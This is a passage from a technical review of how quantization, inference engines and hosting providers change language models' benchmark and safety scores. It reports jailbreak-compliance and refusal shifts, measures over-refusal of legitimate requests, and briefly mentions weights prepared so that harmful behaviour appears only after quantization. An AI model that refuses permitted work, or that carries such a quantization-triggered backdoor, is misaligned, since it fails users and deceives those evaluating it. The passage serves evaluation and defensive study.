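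Neither sign-reversed result is significant on its own, although each differs clearly from the real build. The random builds also vary a lot. Their six results for Llama-3.2-3B have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, which puts the real build about 1.8 standard deviations from their mean. For Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation is 2.1 points, and the real build is about 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. All three shuffled builds of Llama-3.2-3B moved in the same direction as the real one, by nearly half as much on average.

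Each pattern of errors seems to have its own effect on the score, which an evaluator cannot infer from the size of the errors. One shuffled build changed Llama-3.2-3B's score by −7.3 points, and one Gaussian build changed it by +6.5. The experiment therefore does not show that rounding is more harmful than other errors of the same size.

### The same model in other 4-bit formats

The shifts differed between quantizers, as expected, since different quantizers leave different errors. AWQ moved Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8 points in the forced start, close to the default build, but moved Llama-3.2-3B by only +1.0 in the free start. GPTQ moved Llama-3.2-3B by −5.2. MXFP4 left Qwen2.5-3B nearly unchanged at −0.7 and moved Llama-3.2-3B by −16.0.

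Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model (−1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +2.5 for Llama-3.2-3B). Extra bits do not explain this, because Kaya's Q4_K_M file averages 5.00 bits per weight, and a round-to-nearest build with groups of 32 and the same average shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.1 points. Q4_K_M still changed 15.8% of individual labels for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Kadadekar's small changes for Q4_K_M support the same conclusion, which is encouraging for the second evaluator, who has a Q4_K_M copy of a 30-billion-weight model. But all of this evidence comes from models no larger than about 7 billion weights. Kaya also made his files without an importance matrix, while a third party may have used one to make the evaluator's copy.

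Knowing that a model was quantized with GPTQ is not enough to predict how its safety scores will change. In Kadadekar's audit, the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 3B refused 20.9 points less often than the baseline. Kaya's GPTQ build of the same model complied less often with jailbreak prompts. The studies used different prompts, quantization software and engines, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither could have been predicted from the other.

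Kaya's results cover three small models from two vendors, with greedy decoding and short replies. The main judge was itself a 4-bit model from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B, and Kaya checked it against human labels only for the forced start. The direction of the change differs even among these three models, so the percentages are not estimates for chat models in general.

### Cheaper checks

A perplexity check takes less work than a safety test, but it does not reliably identify the risky builds. MXFP4 worsened Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than any other working 4-bit build but barely changed its forced-start behaviour. The half-size error raised Llama-3.2-3B's loss by only 0.005 nats per token, probably too little to show up in a perplexity check, but compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points.

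Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of measures, each pairing a measure of quality with a measure of safety. Every pair had a positive correlation in at least one model and a negative correlation in another. Unrelated measures would usually produce mixed signs too, because if the sign were random in each of six models, all six would agree only 3% of the time. But the results do show that quality and refusal don't always fall together.

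Measurements inside the model have not worked much better. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. Kadadekar found that this direction hardly moved in any quantized build, including those whose refusals collapsed. Kaya measured how far each prompt pushed the activations along this direction. The distance was lower in Qwen2.5-3B's default 4-bit build than in bf16, as expected, but it was also lower in MXFP4 and a Gaussian build that did not comply more often.

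Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, propose a different internal measure. They read which words the model's internal state favours just before the reply begins, and test whether words about danger are more common for harmful prompts than for safe prompts with alarming vocabulary. They applied this to six models in bf16, INT8 and INT4. The method might help explain why a model stops refusing after quantization, because it distinguishes a model that no longer detects danger from one that detects it and complies anyway. It cannot replace a test of the replies, since a model that detects danger may still comply.

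Kadadekar also built a score from the wording of refusals, using features such as their length and the variety of their openings. The score flagged all ten of the most worrying builds (the nine above and a borderline case) and labelled 23 of the 45 as low-risk. However, Kadadekar chose its features and thresholds using the same 45 builds. Calculating the score also requires the build's replies to harmful prompts, so an evaluator still has to do most of a safety test.

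### Percentages and percentage points in the clinical study

Twagirayezu and Mitra gave their five models 450 harmful medical requests from MedSafetyBench. With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 0.373 to 0.307. They report this as −17.8%, which is a relative change, the difference divided by the original rate:

(0.307 − 0.373) ÷ 0.373 ≈ −18%

The small difference from the published figure comes from rounding. The absolute change is 37.3% minus 30.7%, or 6.6 percentage points, about 30 of the 450 requests.

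Relative changes can reverse the order of importance, as this comparison across studies shows:

| Model and measure | Original | 4-bit | Points | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusals | 37.3% | 30.7% | −6.6 | −17.8% |
| Meditron-7B, refusals | 10.2% | 7.3% | −2.9 | −28.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B, successful attacks | 18.5% | 36.0% | +17.5 | +94.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks complied with | 45.0% | 34.8% | −10.3 | −22.8% |

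Meditron-7B had the larger relative drop in refusals of the two medical results, but it lost only about 13 refusals, compared with 30 for Qwen2.5-7B. A relative change also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals fell by 18%, but its non-refusals rose by only 11%, from 62.7% to 69.3%. The change is 6.6 percentage points either way, so that figure is safer to report, along with the two rates used to calculate it.

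Twagirayezu and Mitra stress that Qwen2.5-7B was also the model that best kept its accuracy after quantization. At 4 bits it lost at most 1.7% of its original score on any of the three multiple-choice tests. Meditron-7B in fact did better, with no change in its scores, but on two of the tests it was close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals still degraded, even though its accuracy barely changed.

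The evidence for the loss itself is modest. The 6.6-point fall would be about two standard errors if the two runs were independent samples, and it was the largest absolute fall the study reports on this test. The study used a keyword classifier to identify refusals. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, even a corrected keyword detector exaggerated the effect of 4-bit quantization, recording a 4.7-point fall in refusal against their human-calibrated estimate of 3.6 points.

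The size of that exaggeration is a poor guide to the error in Twagirayezu and Mitra's classifier, which uses different keywords on different models. The differences between models are much more reliable. In FP16, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models, so the choice of model mattered far more than the precision.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A lower compliance rate on jailbreak prompts is an improvement only if the model still answers legitimate requests. Refusing those is called *over-refusal*. The usual test for it is XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

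Kaya used these prompts and 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build refused the XSTest prompts about as often as bf16 did, but it refused 15.2% of the jailbreak-style requests, up from 9.5%. The build seems to have become more likely to refuse requests because of their style, which would lead it to refuse some legitimate users. Its 10.3-point fall in jailbreak compliance therefore probably does not reflect better recognition of harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison and did not correct it for multiple tests, so it needs to be repeated.

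The other two models instead refused less often at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell by 6.4 percentage points on XSTest, though this drop was not significant after correction, and Qwen3-4B's fell by 8.6 points on the jailbreak-style requests.

Abbas and colleagues found even larger changes in their smaller models. Over-refusal rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average over all eight models moved only from 18.6% to 19.1%, although four of them changed significantly. Reporting only the average would therefore suggest that quantization had no effect on over-refusal.

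### Quantizing the attention cache

An operator can change how often a model refuses, without changing the weights file, by quantizing the attention cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized this cache in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and tested them on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The bit width at which refusals began to collapse varied by four bits between model families, so no single width was safe for all of them.

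That 15.2% is a share of the original refusals, so it would amount to 12.2 percentage points for a model that had refused 80% of the prompts. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* also focuses on prompts that flip from refusal to compliance, and flips in one direction can accumulate without changing the overall rate, as happened with Kaya's 8-bit builds. But the study includes 450 prompts that test for over-refusal, which give some view of flips in the opposite direction.

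Results here also depend on how refusals are detected. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which compressing Qwen2.5-3B's cache reduced the refusals found by keyword matching but not those found by a trained classifier.

### Knowledge that returns after rounding

Some safety researchers try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model after training, a process called *unlearning*. The 2024 paper *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reported that quantizing a model to 4 bits after unlearning can bring back knowledge that the process seemed to remove.

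Rounding may explain why quantization can undo unlearning. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.034 to 0.032, the two values remain distinct in bf16. On a 4-bit grid with a step of 0.01, both round to 0.03, so quantization erases the change. If this happens to enough weights, the quantized model will resemble a quantized copy of the model before unlearning. To survive, the change would have to move the weight past a rounding boundary, for example below 0.025, but unlearning methods usually keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities.

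Another possible remedy is to alter the quantizer. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), which cites the unlearning paper, presents one of a group of methods that try to preserve safety behaviour during compression. Models quantized this way need the same tests as any other build, and preserving refusals would not show that unlearning survives quantization.

A different risk is deliberate, since an attacker can prepare weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after someone quantizes them.

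### What a bf16 safety score establishes about a 4-bit build

A bf16 score measures how the original weights behaved on a set of prompts in one run configuration. It is a reasonable first guess at a 4-bit build's score, especially if the original model refuses nearly every prompt. In most of the models Prasad and Pal tested, 4-bit AWQ did not raise the attack success rate.

A model's bf16 safety score does not limit how much its behavior can change after quantization. If the original complies with 10% of harmful requests, one 4-bit build could comply with 16% and another with 5%. A third could stay at 10% but start refusing legitimate questions. The bf16 score is also of little use for predicting which individual prompts the 4-bit build will refuse, though this is partly true for the original too. When Kaya sampled two replies to each forced-start prompt from the same bf16 weights, the labels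 disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, since none of his 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction. The second evaluator cannot follow this advice because 30 billion weights at 8.5 bits take up about 32 GB, too much for her card. She can still run the safety prompts on the 4-bit file, which is the only way to get direct evidence about it. To attribute a change to the 4-bit weights, she also needs a 16-bit run in her own engine, since the engine alone can change a JailbreakBench score. If nobody can supply that run, she can publish the 4-bit safety score as a measurement of her build, but not of quantization's effect on the model.

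## Observations of models served by hosting providers

An evaluator without enough hardware can pay a provider to run the model. Several groups have compared providers that host the same open weights and found that scores differed between providers, in some cases by far more than good 4-bit quantization usually lowers them. When someone traced the cause, it was mostly a serving fault, such as a truncated reply or an ignored setting. None of the groups isolated the effect of precision, because customers cannot set it.

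### What a customer can see

An *endpoint* is the address at which a provider serves one model. The customer sends a prompt and some settings, and gets back text, a token count and usually a code for why the reply ended. The provider chooses the weights file, the precision, the engine and the GPUs, and batches the customer's requests with other people's. Of the nine providers that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) examined in *Model Equality Testing*, only two disclosed an optimisation that changes a model's outputs. Together.ai mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses stored replies for similar prompts.

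Providers can also update their software without renaming the model. OpenAI's API returns a code, the system fingerprint, that is meant to reveal such changes. According to tianpan.co's *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), OpenAI's documentation says only that outputs "will mostly be identical" when the fingerprint, seed and settings all match. A new fingerprint is therefore a useful warning, but evaluators can't rely on the fingerprint to reveal every change.

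A routing service also hides the choice of provider. OpenRouter, for example, offers many providers through a single address and can send successive requests to different ones. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 providers in their sample, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1. They calculate that routing could have cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with the official endpoint, which gives routing services a good reason to switch providers. They work for a company that runs such a service, and they measured price, speed and compatibility but not the quality of the answers.

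### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, ran five open models on GPQA Diamond for *Why benchmarking is hard* and changed only the hosting provider. The models were gpt-oss-120b (at three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2 0905 Instruct and Qwen3 235B. Each provider's score was an average over four runs. Every model's score varied with the provider, some much more than others.

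Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly when its requests succeed would score 72% if 10% of its requests failed even after the retries. This rule suits a test of providers, since a customer gets nothing from a failed request. On its public benchmarking hub, Epoch AI instead resolves errors before reporting a score, except in extreme cases.

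The team found these faults:

| Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Rate-limit errors | six providers, especially with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter |
| Empty or cut-off replies below the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| A lower token limit than advertised | three providers, including SiliconFlow and Cerebras |
| A token limit too low for the test | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras with gpt-oss-120b |
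| Reasoning-effort setting lost on the way | Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, with gpt-oss-120b |
| Ten-minute timeouts | a few replies |
| Endless repetition | rare |

Epoch AI dropped providers whose token limits were too low for a model. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA questions. Bedrock never received the reasoning-effort setting, so performance was the same at the low, medium and high levels. An evaluator who ran only the high level would have seen no sign of the problem.

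Most of these faults are unrelated to number formats. Some providers may also have served quantized weights, but the experiment could not separate the effect of quantization from the other faults. Epoch AI notes that methods for detecting quantization require a correct local deployment, knowledge of the provider's engine, and control of settings such as the seed, which not every provider offers.

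Small gaps between providers are also hard to interpret on a test of 198 questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The difference was not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with established models such as Qwen3. This is a problem for evaluators, who usually want to test a model in the weeks after its release.

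The format of the request can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own API format and the widely used OpenAI format. OpenRouter paid for the experiments on its platform, although Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.

### Fifteen months of gpt-oss-120b

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and their hosts, has tested gpt-oss-120b for long enough to show how endpoints change. It began comparing the model's providers within days of OpenAI releasing it in August 2025. The comparison used 32 runs of AIME 2025, 16 of GPQA Diamond and 8 of IFBench, a test of instruction following, according to *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*. In August 2026 the company introduced an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which expresses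 an endpoint's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a reference run on the company's own machines.

The first two columns below give median accuracy on AIME 2025, from Willison (2025), *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. The last two give the index, and the version 1.1 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. All figures are percentages, but accuracy and the index measure different things.

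| Provider | AIME, 15 Aug 2025 | AIME, 20 Aug 2025 | Index v1.0, Aug 2026 | Index v1.1, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3 | 80.0 | 101 | 104 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 | 93 | 97 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 | 86 | 90 |
| Cerebras | 93.3 | 93.3 | 87 | 92 |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3 | 72 | 78 |
| Together.ai | 93.3 | 93.3 | – | 81 |
| DeepInfra | 93.3 | 93.3 | 97 | 98 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | – | – | – |

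Lucas Pickup of Microsoft confirmed that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort instead of high. This explains Azure's low score, and its median rose from 24 correct answers out of 30 to 28 after the fix. Nobody outside Microsoft could have identified the cause from the scores alone, and a reader might easily have blamed quantization. Compression is a likely cause of a low score only for CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed versions of open models.

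Bedrock had the lowest score on 20 August 2025 and the highest index a year later. The tests differ, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust old rankings of providers.

### How the accuracy index works

The 2026 index combines three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks with three repeats, 250 hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam with ten repeats, and 25 questions about very long documents with ten repeats. According to the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, Artificial Analysis divides an endpoint's score on each test by the reference score and averages the three ratios. An endpoint is at parity if the 95% confidence interval around its result includes 100%. The interval allows for variation in both the endpoint's runs and the reference runs.

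The reference for gpt-oss-120b is the released MXFP4 weights run on eight B200 GPUs in SGLang 0.5.13.post1, with a bf16 attention cache. The references for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 use an 8-bit cache. Parity therefore means agreement with a sensible deployment at the developer's recommended precision, which is already 4 or 8 bits for these models.

An average can conceal where the loss occurred. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on tool calling against 37% for the reference. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be

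(22/37 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 86%

even though it reasoned perfectly well. Tool calling depends heavily on how the provider's software parses the model's text, so an index of 86% says little about the weights.

Output length explains many of the other losses. The GLM-5.2 endpoints with the strictest output limits scored at most half the reference score on Humanity's Last Exam, because they cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning. The lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference.

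Index values are harder to compare over time. Of the twelve gpt-oss-120b providers with a value in both versions, eleven had a higher value in the later one, and the average change across all twelve was almost three points. A change in the test or the reference run would raise nearly every value at once, and seems at least as likely an explanation as twelve companies improving their software in the same three months. The long-document test did change in version 1.1, to narrow its confidence intervals.

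The index also leaves out most failed requests. When an endpoint has several runs from the same day, Artificial Analysis uses the one with the fewest errors, and it will rerun an endpoint if the provider asks. DeepInfra's index in version 1.1 is 98%, but 31.6% of requests to it failed in Artificial Analysis's separate speed tests. If an evaluator counted each failed request as a wrong answer without retrying, the model's score could fall by nearly a third, even though the endpoint almost matches the reference.

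### Moonshot AI's checks on other hosts

Moonshot AI develops the Kimi models, sells access to them and publishes their weights for others to host. After finding that third-party hosts handled tool calls differently, it released a test for hosts, described in *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The test sends a fixed set of conversations to the host's endpoint. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of the test, explains that it compares both the decision to call a tool and the contents of the call with results from Moonshot's own API.

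Agreement on when to call a tool is measured by an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared calls divided by the total number of calls from both sides. If Moonshot's API calls a tool on 100 prompts, the vendor does so on 90, and 75 of those prompts are the same, the score is

2 × 75 ÷ (100 + 90) ≈ 0.79

The threshold for Kimi K2 Thinking is 0.73. It has to be well below 1 because the test uses a sampling temperature of 1.0, so even two runs of the official API would disagree on some prompts. With a threshold this low, the test could miss a modest change in the weights.

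In results dated 15 November 2025, Moonshot's official API made 1,958 tool calls, its faster "Turbo" endpoint made 1,984, and Fireworks made 1,703. All three had a schema accuracy of 100%, meaning every call was correctly formatted, but Fireworks made 13% fewer calls than the official API. A check of formatting alone would have missed this difference. Earlier gaps were larger. ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports one host of Kimi K2 whose similarity was 38 points lower than the official implementation's.

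The later Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, tests much more than tool calls. It has six parts, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives official scores for three of them: 91.0 on OCRBench (reading text in images), 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 78.8 on MMMU Pro Vision (questions about images). The verifier includes AIME because its long replies expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. The other parts cover tool calls, software engineering and the handling of settings. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard, but the announcement includes no vendor scores.

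The check on settings comes first because Moonshot found that wrong decoding parameters caused many of the anomalies users reported. Its own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* sends wrong values and checks that the host rejects them. A host that accepts them may produce worse replies without an error message.

These tests use Moonshot's hosted API as the standard, and the vendors under test compete with that API. That doesn't invalidate the results, but a vendor that ran the released weights faithfully could still fail if Moonshot's API did something not specified in the public files. Diagnosing a failure can also require access to the deployment. When a developer tried to reproduce Moonshot's tool-calling results in the vLLM engine, outdated chat templates caused part of the trouble, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*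 tells users which versions to avoid. A customer of an endpoint would have seen only bad tool calls, without being able to inspect or change the deployment as the developer could.

### A statistical test for a changed model

Gao and colleagues aimed to detect changes without relying on a benchmark score. Their *two-sample test* compares replies from a trusted copy of the model with replies from the endpoint, using the same prompts and settings, to check whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

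The test needs a measure of similarity between texts. The version that worked best simply counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same token. Suppose that two replies from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two replies from the endpoint also match at 12, and one reply from each matches at only 9. The distance between the two sources, before scaling, is

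12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6

If the endpoint served the same model, the distance would be near zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the evaluator can pool the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of at least 6, the test flags the endpoint at the 5% level.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies per prompt, the test had a median *power* of 77.4% against quantized or watermarked models, meaning that it detected a real change about three times in four. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to recognise its own output later. Power was much lower when the only change was from full precision to FP16.

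Real endpoints return characters instead of tokens, which makes changes harder to find. For Llama-3.1 8B, the test then had the following power:

| What the endpoint served instead | Power |
|---|---|
| 4-bit NF4 copy | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| Watermarked copy | 32% |
| 8-bit copy | 7% |

A test at the 5% level flags an unchanged model up to 5% of the time, so a test with 7% power can barely distinguish the 8-bit quantized version of this model from the original.

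Gao and colleagues then applied the test to 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a stricter 1% significance level. They accepted either full precision or FP16 as faithful. Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint at Azure, DeepInfra and Together.ai passed, as did Anyscale's only endpoint. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

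A pass is weak evidence that an endpoint serves unquantized weights, because Together.ai passed in every case although it disclosed that it used quantization. The paper declares that Percy Liang co-founded Together.ai, and the team did not share its results with any provider before publication.

A failed test also does not identify the cause. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the original model's. A lower temperature than the customer requested would have that effect, but other changes might too. Some differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the released weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Yet a large distance does not necessarily mean a lower score. On HumanEval, the distance between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in their difference in accuracy.

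The audit is more than two years old, so I would not use its list of failures to choose a provider today. Its method is less dated because it needs no answer key and works on whatever prompts an evaluator cares about.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Differences of this kind also occur when a developer hosts its own model. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded some replies in August and September 2025.

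From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The rate on Amazon Bedrock never exceeded 0.18%. Routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. This could degrade an entire agent task made up of dozens of requests.

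On 25 August, a faulty setting on TPU servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. The fault affected Anthropic's own API but not the same models on Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

The remaining fault did involve number formats. Claude computed next-token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to FP32. As a result, two steps could disagree about which token was most probable, and the software sometimes discarded that token. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. Removing the workaround in late August exposed another bug. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens gave completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved some operations to FP32.

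Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the degradation that users reported. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The effect on benchmark scores may also have been too small to detect, because only some requests were misrouted. If misrouted requests had been correct 10 percentage points less often, a benchmark run in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, would have lost only 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points. One run in early August would have lost less than 0.1 points, and an outside evaluator would have had little chance of noticing either drop.

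### Repeating a request through a router

A hosted model can give different outputs for the same input even when the model's name is fixed and the temperature is set to zero. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology. They sent each sentence 100 times to eight models, hosted by 33 providers in total. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label every time. When the team ran the same task on its own hardware, the results were perfectly reproducible.

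Requiring the same label in all 100 calls is a strict standard. A sentence that gets a different label in only 1% of calls has a 63% chance of failing it (1 − 0.99^100), so the 26% figure does not mean that most individual labels were unreliable. A researcher who labels each sentence once would care more about the share of calls that depart from the usual label.

Using a single provider helps, but for five of the eight models most of the variation arose within providers. Thinking Machines Lab's experiments suggest that changing batches would produce this pattern. A provider that runs several differently configured servers under one name would also produce it, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the labels alone.

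### Running an evaluation through an API

An evaluator using an API can prevent or detect many of the faults above without seeing the provider's configuration. The easiest precaution is a short trial before the main run. The same hard questions sent at low and high reasoning effort should produce clearly different token counts. If they do not, the setting is probably not taking effect, as happened at Azure and Bedrock. A few questions that need very long answers will reveal a hidden output limit. If requests go through a router, the evaluator should select one provider and turn off automatic fallback.

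During the run, the evaluator should save the raw responses, including error messages and the code showing why each reply ended. Higton and colleagues likewise recommend reporting raw responses and the fullest available metadata. The evaluator should count failed requests separately from wrong answers. Spreading repeats over several days gives some protection against a temporary fault.

A reference run is more informative than any of these checks. The evaluator runs the same questions on the developer's own endpoint, or on a self-hosted copy, to see whether the provider's score is unusually low. Epoch AI warns that developers' endpoints often have weaker data-security guarantees than third-party ones, so an evaluator with a private test may prefer not to run it there. The evaluator could instead compare the provider with the developer's endpoint on a public benchmark, but this might miss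 faults that affect only the private questions.

Evidence on safety scores is especially thin because none of these provider comparisons tested refusals. In the nearest result, ndurner found that security evaluation scores for gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between an RTX 5090 with Transformers and an H100 with vLLM. Both the GPU and the engine differed in that comparison, and neither machine belonged to a commercial host. Until somebody tests refusals on hosted models directly, a refusal rate from one endpoint is best reported as specific to that endpoint and the date of the test.

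The second evaluator might rent an endpoint to get the 16-bit run that her own card cannot do. She would be relying on the provider's word about precision, which the first evaluator could help her check. Ten replies to each of 25 prompts, at 50 tokens per reply, are enough for the two-sample test and take little time on the larger machine. If the test flags the endpoint, she should look for another host. If it does not, the provider is probably not serving a crude 4-bit copy but could still be serving 8-bit weights.

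## Surveys of what evaluators disclose, and proposed record formats

Unlike a provider's customers, evaluators who run models on their own machines can look up the precision and the engine, but their published results often leave both out. These details are easy to record during a run and may be impossible to recover a year later.

### How often papers name the engine

After their engine experiments, Pape and colleagues surveyed more than 35,000 papers accepted by five major conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP) between 2023 and 2025. They wanted to find out how many of the papers that ran open models named the software used. Readers can't easily guess it, because there were at least 200 candidates in January 2026: 121 engines that users host themselves, 51 managed platforms and 28 routers. Of these, 44 had had no change to their main code for six months.

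The classification was mostly automatic. A keyword filter first removed papers that were clearly off topic. A language model then read the full text of the rest and picked out 9,018 whose authors had run an open-weight text model. It also searched those papers for the name of an engine and a link to the authors' code. If the link led to GitHub, a script checked the repository for files that describe the software environment, such as a list of required packages.

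| Group | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran an open model | 9,018 | |
| No link to code | 2,257 | 25% of 9,018 |
| … but named the engine in the text | 820 | 36% of 2,257 |
| Direct link to a GitHub repository | 6,098 | 68% of 9,018 |
| … which specified an environment | 3,860 | 63% of 6,098 |
| … which had code but no such file | 1,778 | 29% of 6,098 |
| … which was deleted, empty or only documentation | 460 | 8% of 6,098 |
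| Link to another site, not inspected | 663 | 7% of 9,018 |

The 63% figure includes dead repositories in its denominator. The share that specified an environment was 68% among repositories that still contained code and 43% among all 9,018 papers. An environment file may list vLLM without a version number, and it normally omits the GPU and the precision of the weights. The survey is therefore a generous estimate of how many papers disclose their software, and it doesn't measure how many disclose their precision.

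To check the classifier, Pape and colleagues read 50 papers at each of the three stages. They agreed with it on 88% of its decisions about relevance, 96% about code links and 94% about engines. With only 50 papers, the 88% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. The classifier's mistakes about relevance were mostly overlooked papers that used obscure models, so the true number of relevant papers is probably higher than 9,018. Its mistakes about engines were mostly low-level libraries counted as engines, so the true share of papers without code that name an engine may be a little below 36%.

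"Local" describes these papers loosely, because the classifier was instructed to also include papers that used an open model through a provider. Pape and colleagues report that the classifier was an AWQ-quantized version of Qwen3-235B, and they give its engine (vLLM 0.13.0) and decoding method, which is more than most of the papers in their survey disclose.

### Two averages from one database

Every Eval Ever, the shared database that Batzner and colleagues described in June 2026, shows a similar gap outside conference papers. It holds more than 200,000 results from papers, leaderboards and the logs of evaluation software. The field for the inference platform, meaning the service that ran the model, is missing or marked "unknown" in 98% of rows. But the field is filled in 27% of the time on average if each of the 31 source formats is weighted equally.

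The two figures differ because a few sources supply most of the rows. If one format contributes 900 rows and never names the platform, and another contributes 100 rows and always does, the platform is named in 10% of rows, but the average of the two formats' rates is 50%. In the real database, alphaXiv supplies 71% of the rows, so the 98% mainly reflects how its results arrive. The 27% is an average across formats, so a format with a few dozen rows counts as much as one with many thousands.

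Neither figure measures the share of evaluators who disclose their platform, because a leaderboard may describe its setup on a page that the import script doesn't read, and someone who ran a model at home may have left the platform blank and named the engine in a separate field. The other settings don't seem to be recorded any more often, though. With formats weighted equally, temperature and the token limit are each present in only 23% of rows.

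Missing settings can make a large disagreement between scores impossible to interpret. Published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8, a difference caused by different evaluation software. Every Eval Ever keeps both scores as valid records, so readers can look for the explanation in their metadata if it is filled in.

### The fields of an Every Eval Ever record

Each record is a text file of named fields that describes one evaluation run. Version 0.2.2 of the schema, the rules for what a record may contain, groups them into five blocks:

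- The source block names the organisation that supplied the result. It also states whether the contributor ran the evaluation or copied the score from a document, and whether the evaluator developed the model.
- The model block gives the model's identifier and developer, and the platform or engine that ran it.
- Generation settings include the temperature, the token limit and the number of samples.
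- The results block has one entry per metric, with the score, its uncertainty and whether a lower value is better.
- An optional companion file holds the prompt, reply, reference answer and score for every question, and can also hold token counts and error messages.

A record must also name the evaluation software and give the date the record was created. The date of the run itself is optional, which is a weakness in records of hosted models.

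The schema has no named field for numerical precision, quantization method, GPU type or number of GPUs, though a contributor can put all four in the free-form "additional_details" section. It does have one for the engine, and one of the import tools also lets the contributor supply the engine's version. Free-form entries are much better than nothing, but they are hard to search. One contributor may write "4-bit", another "int4" and a third "Q4_K_M", and a program searching for one of these will miss the others.

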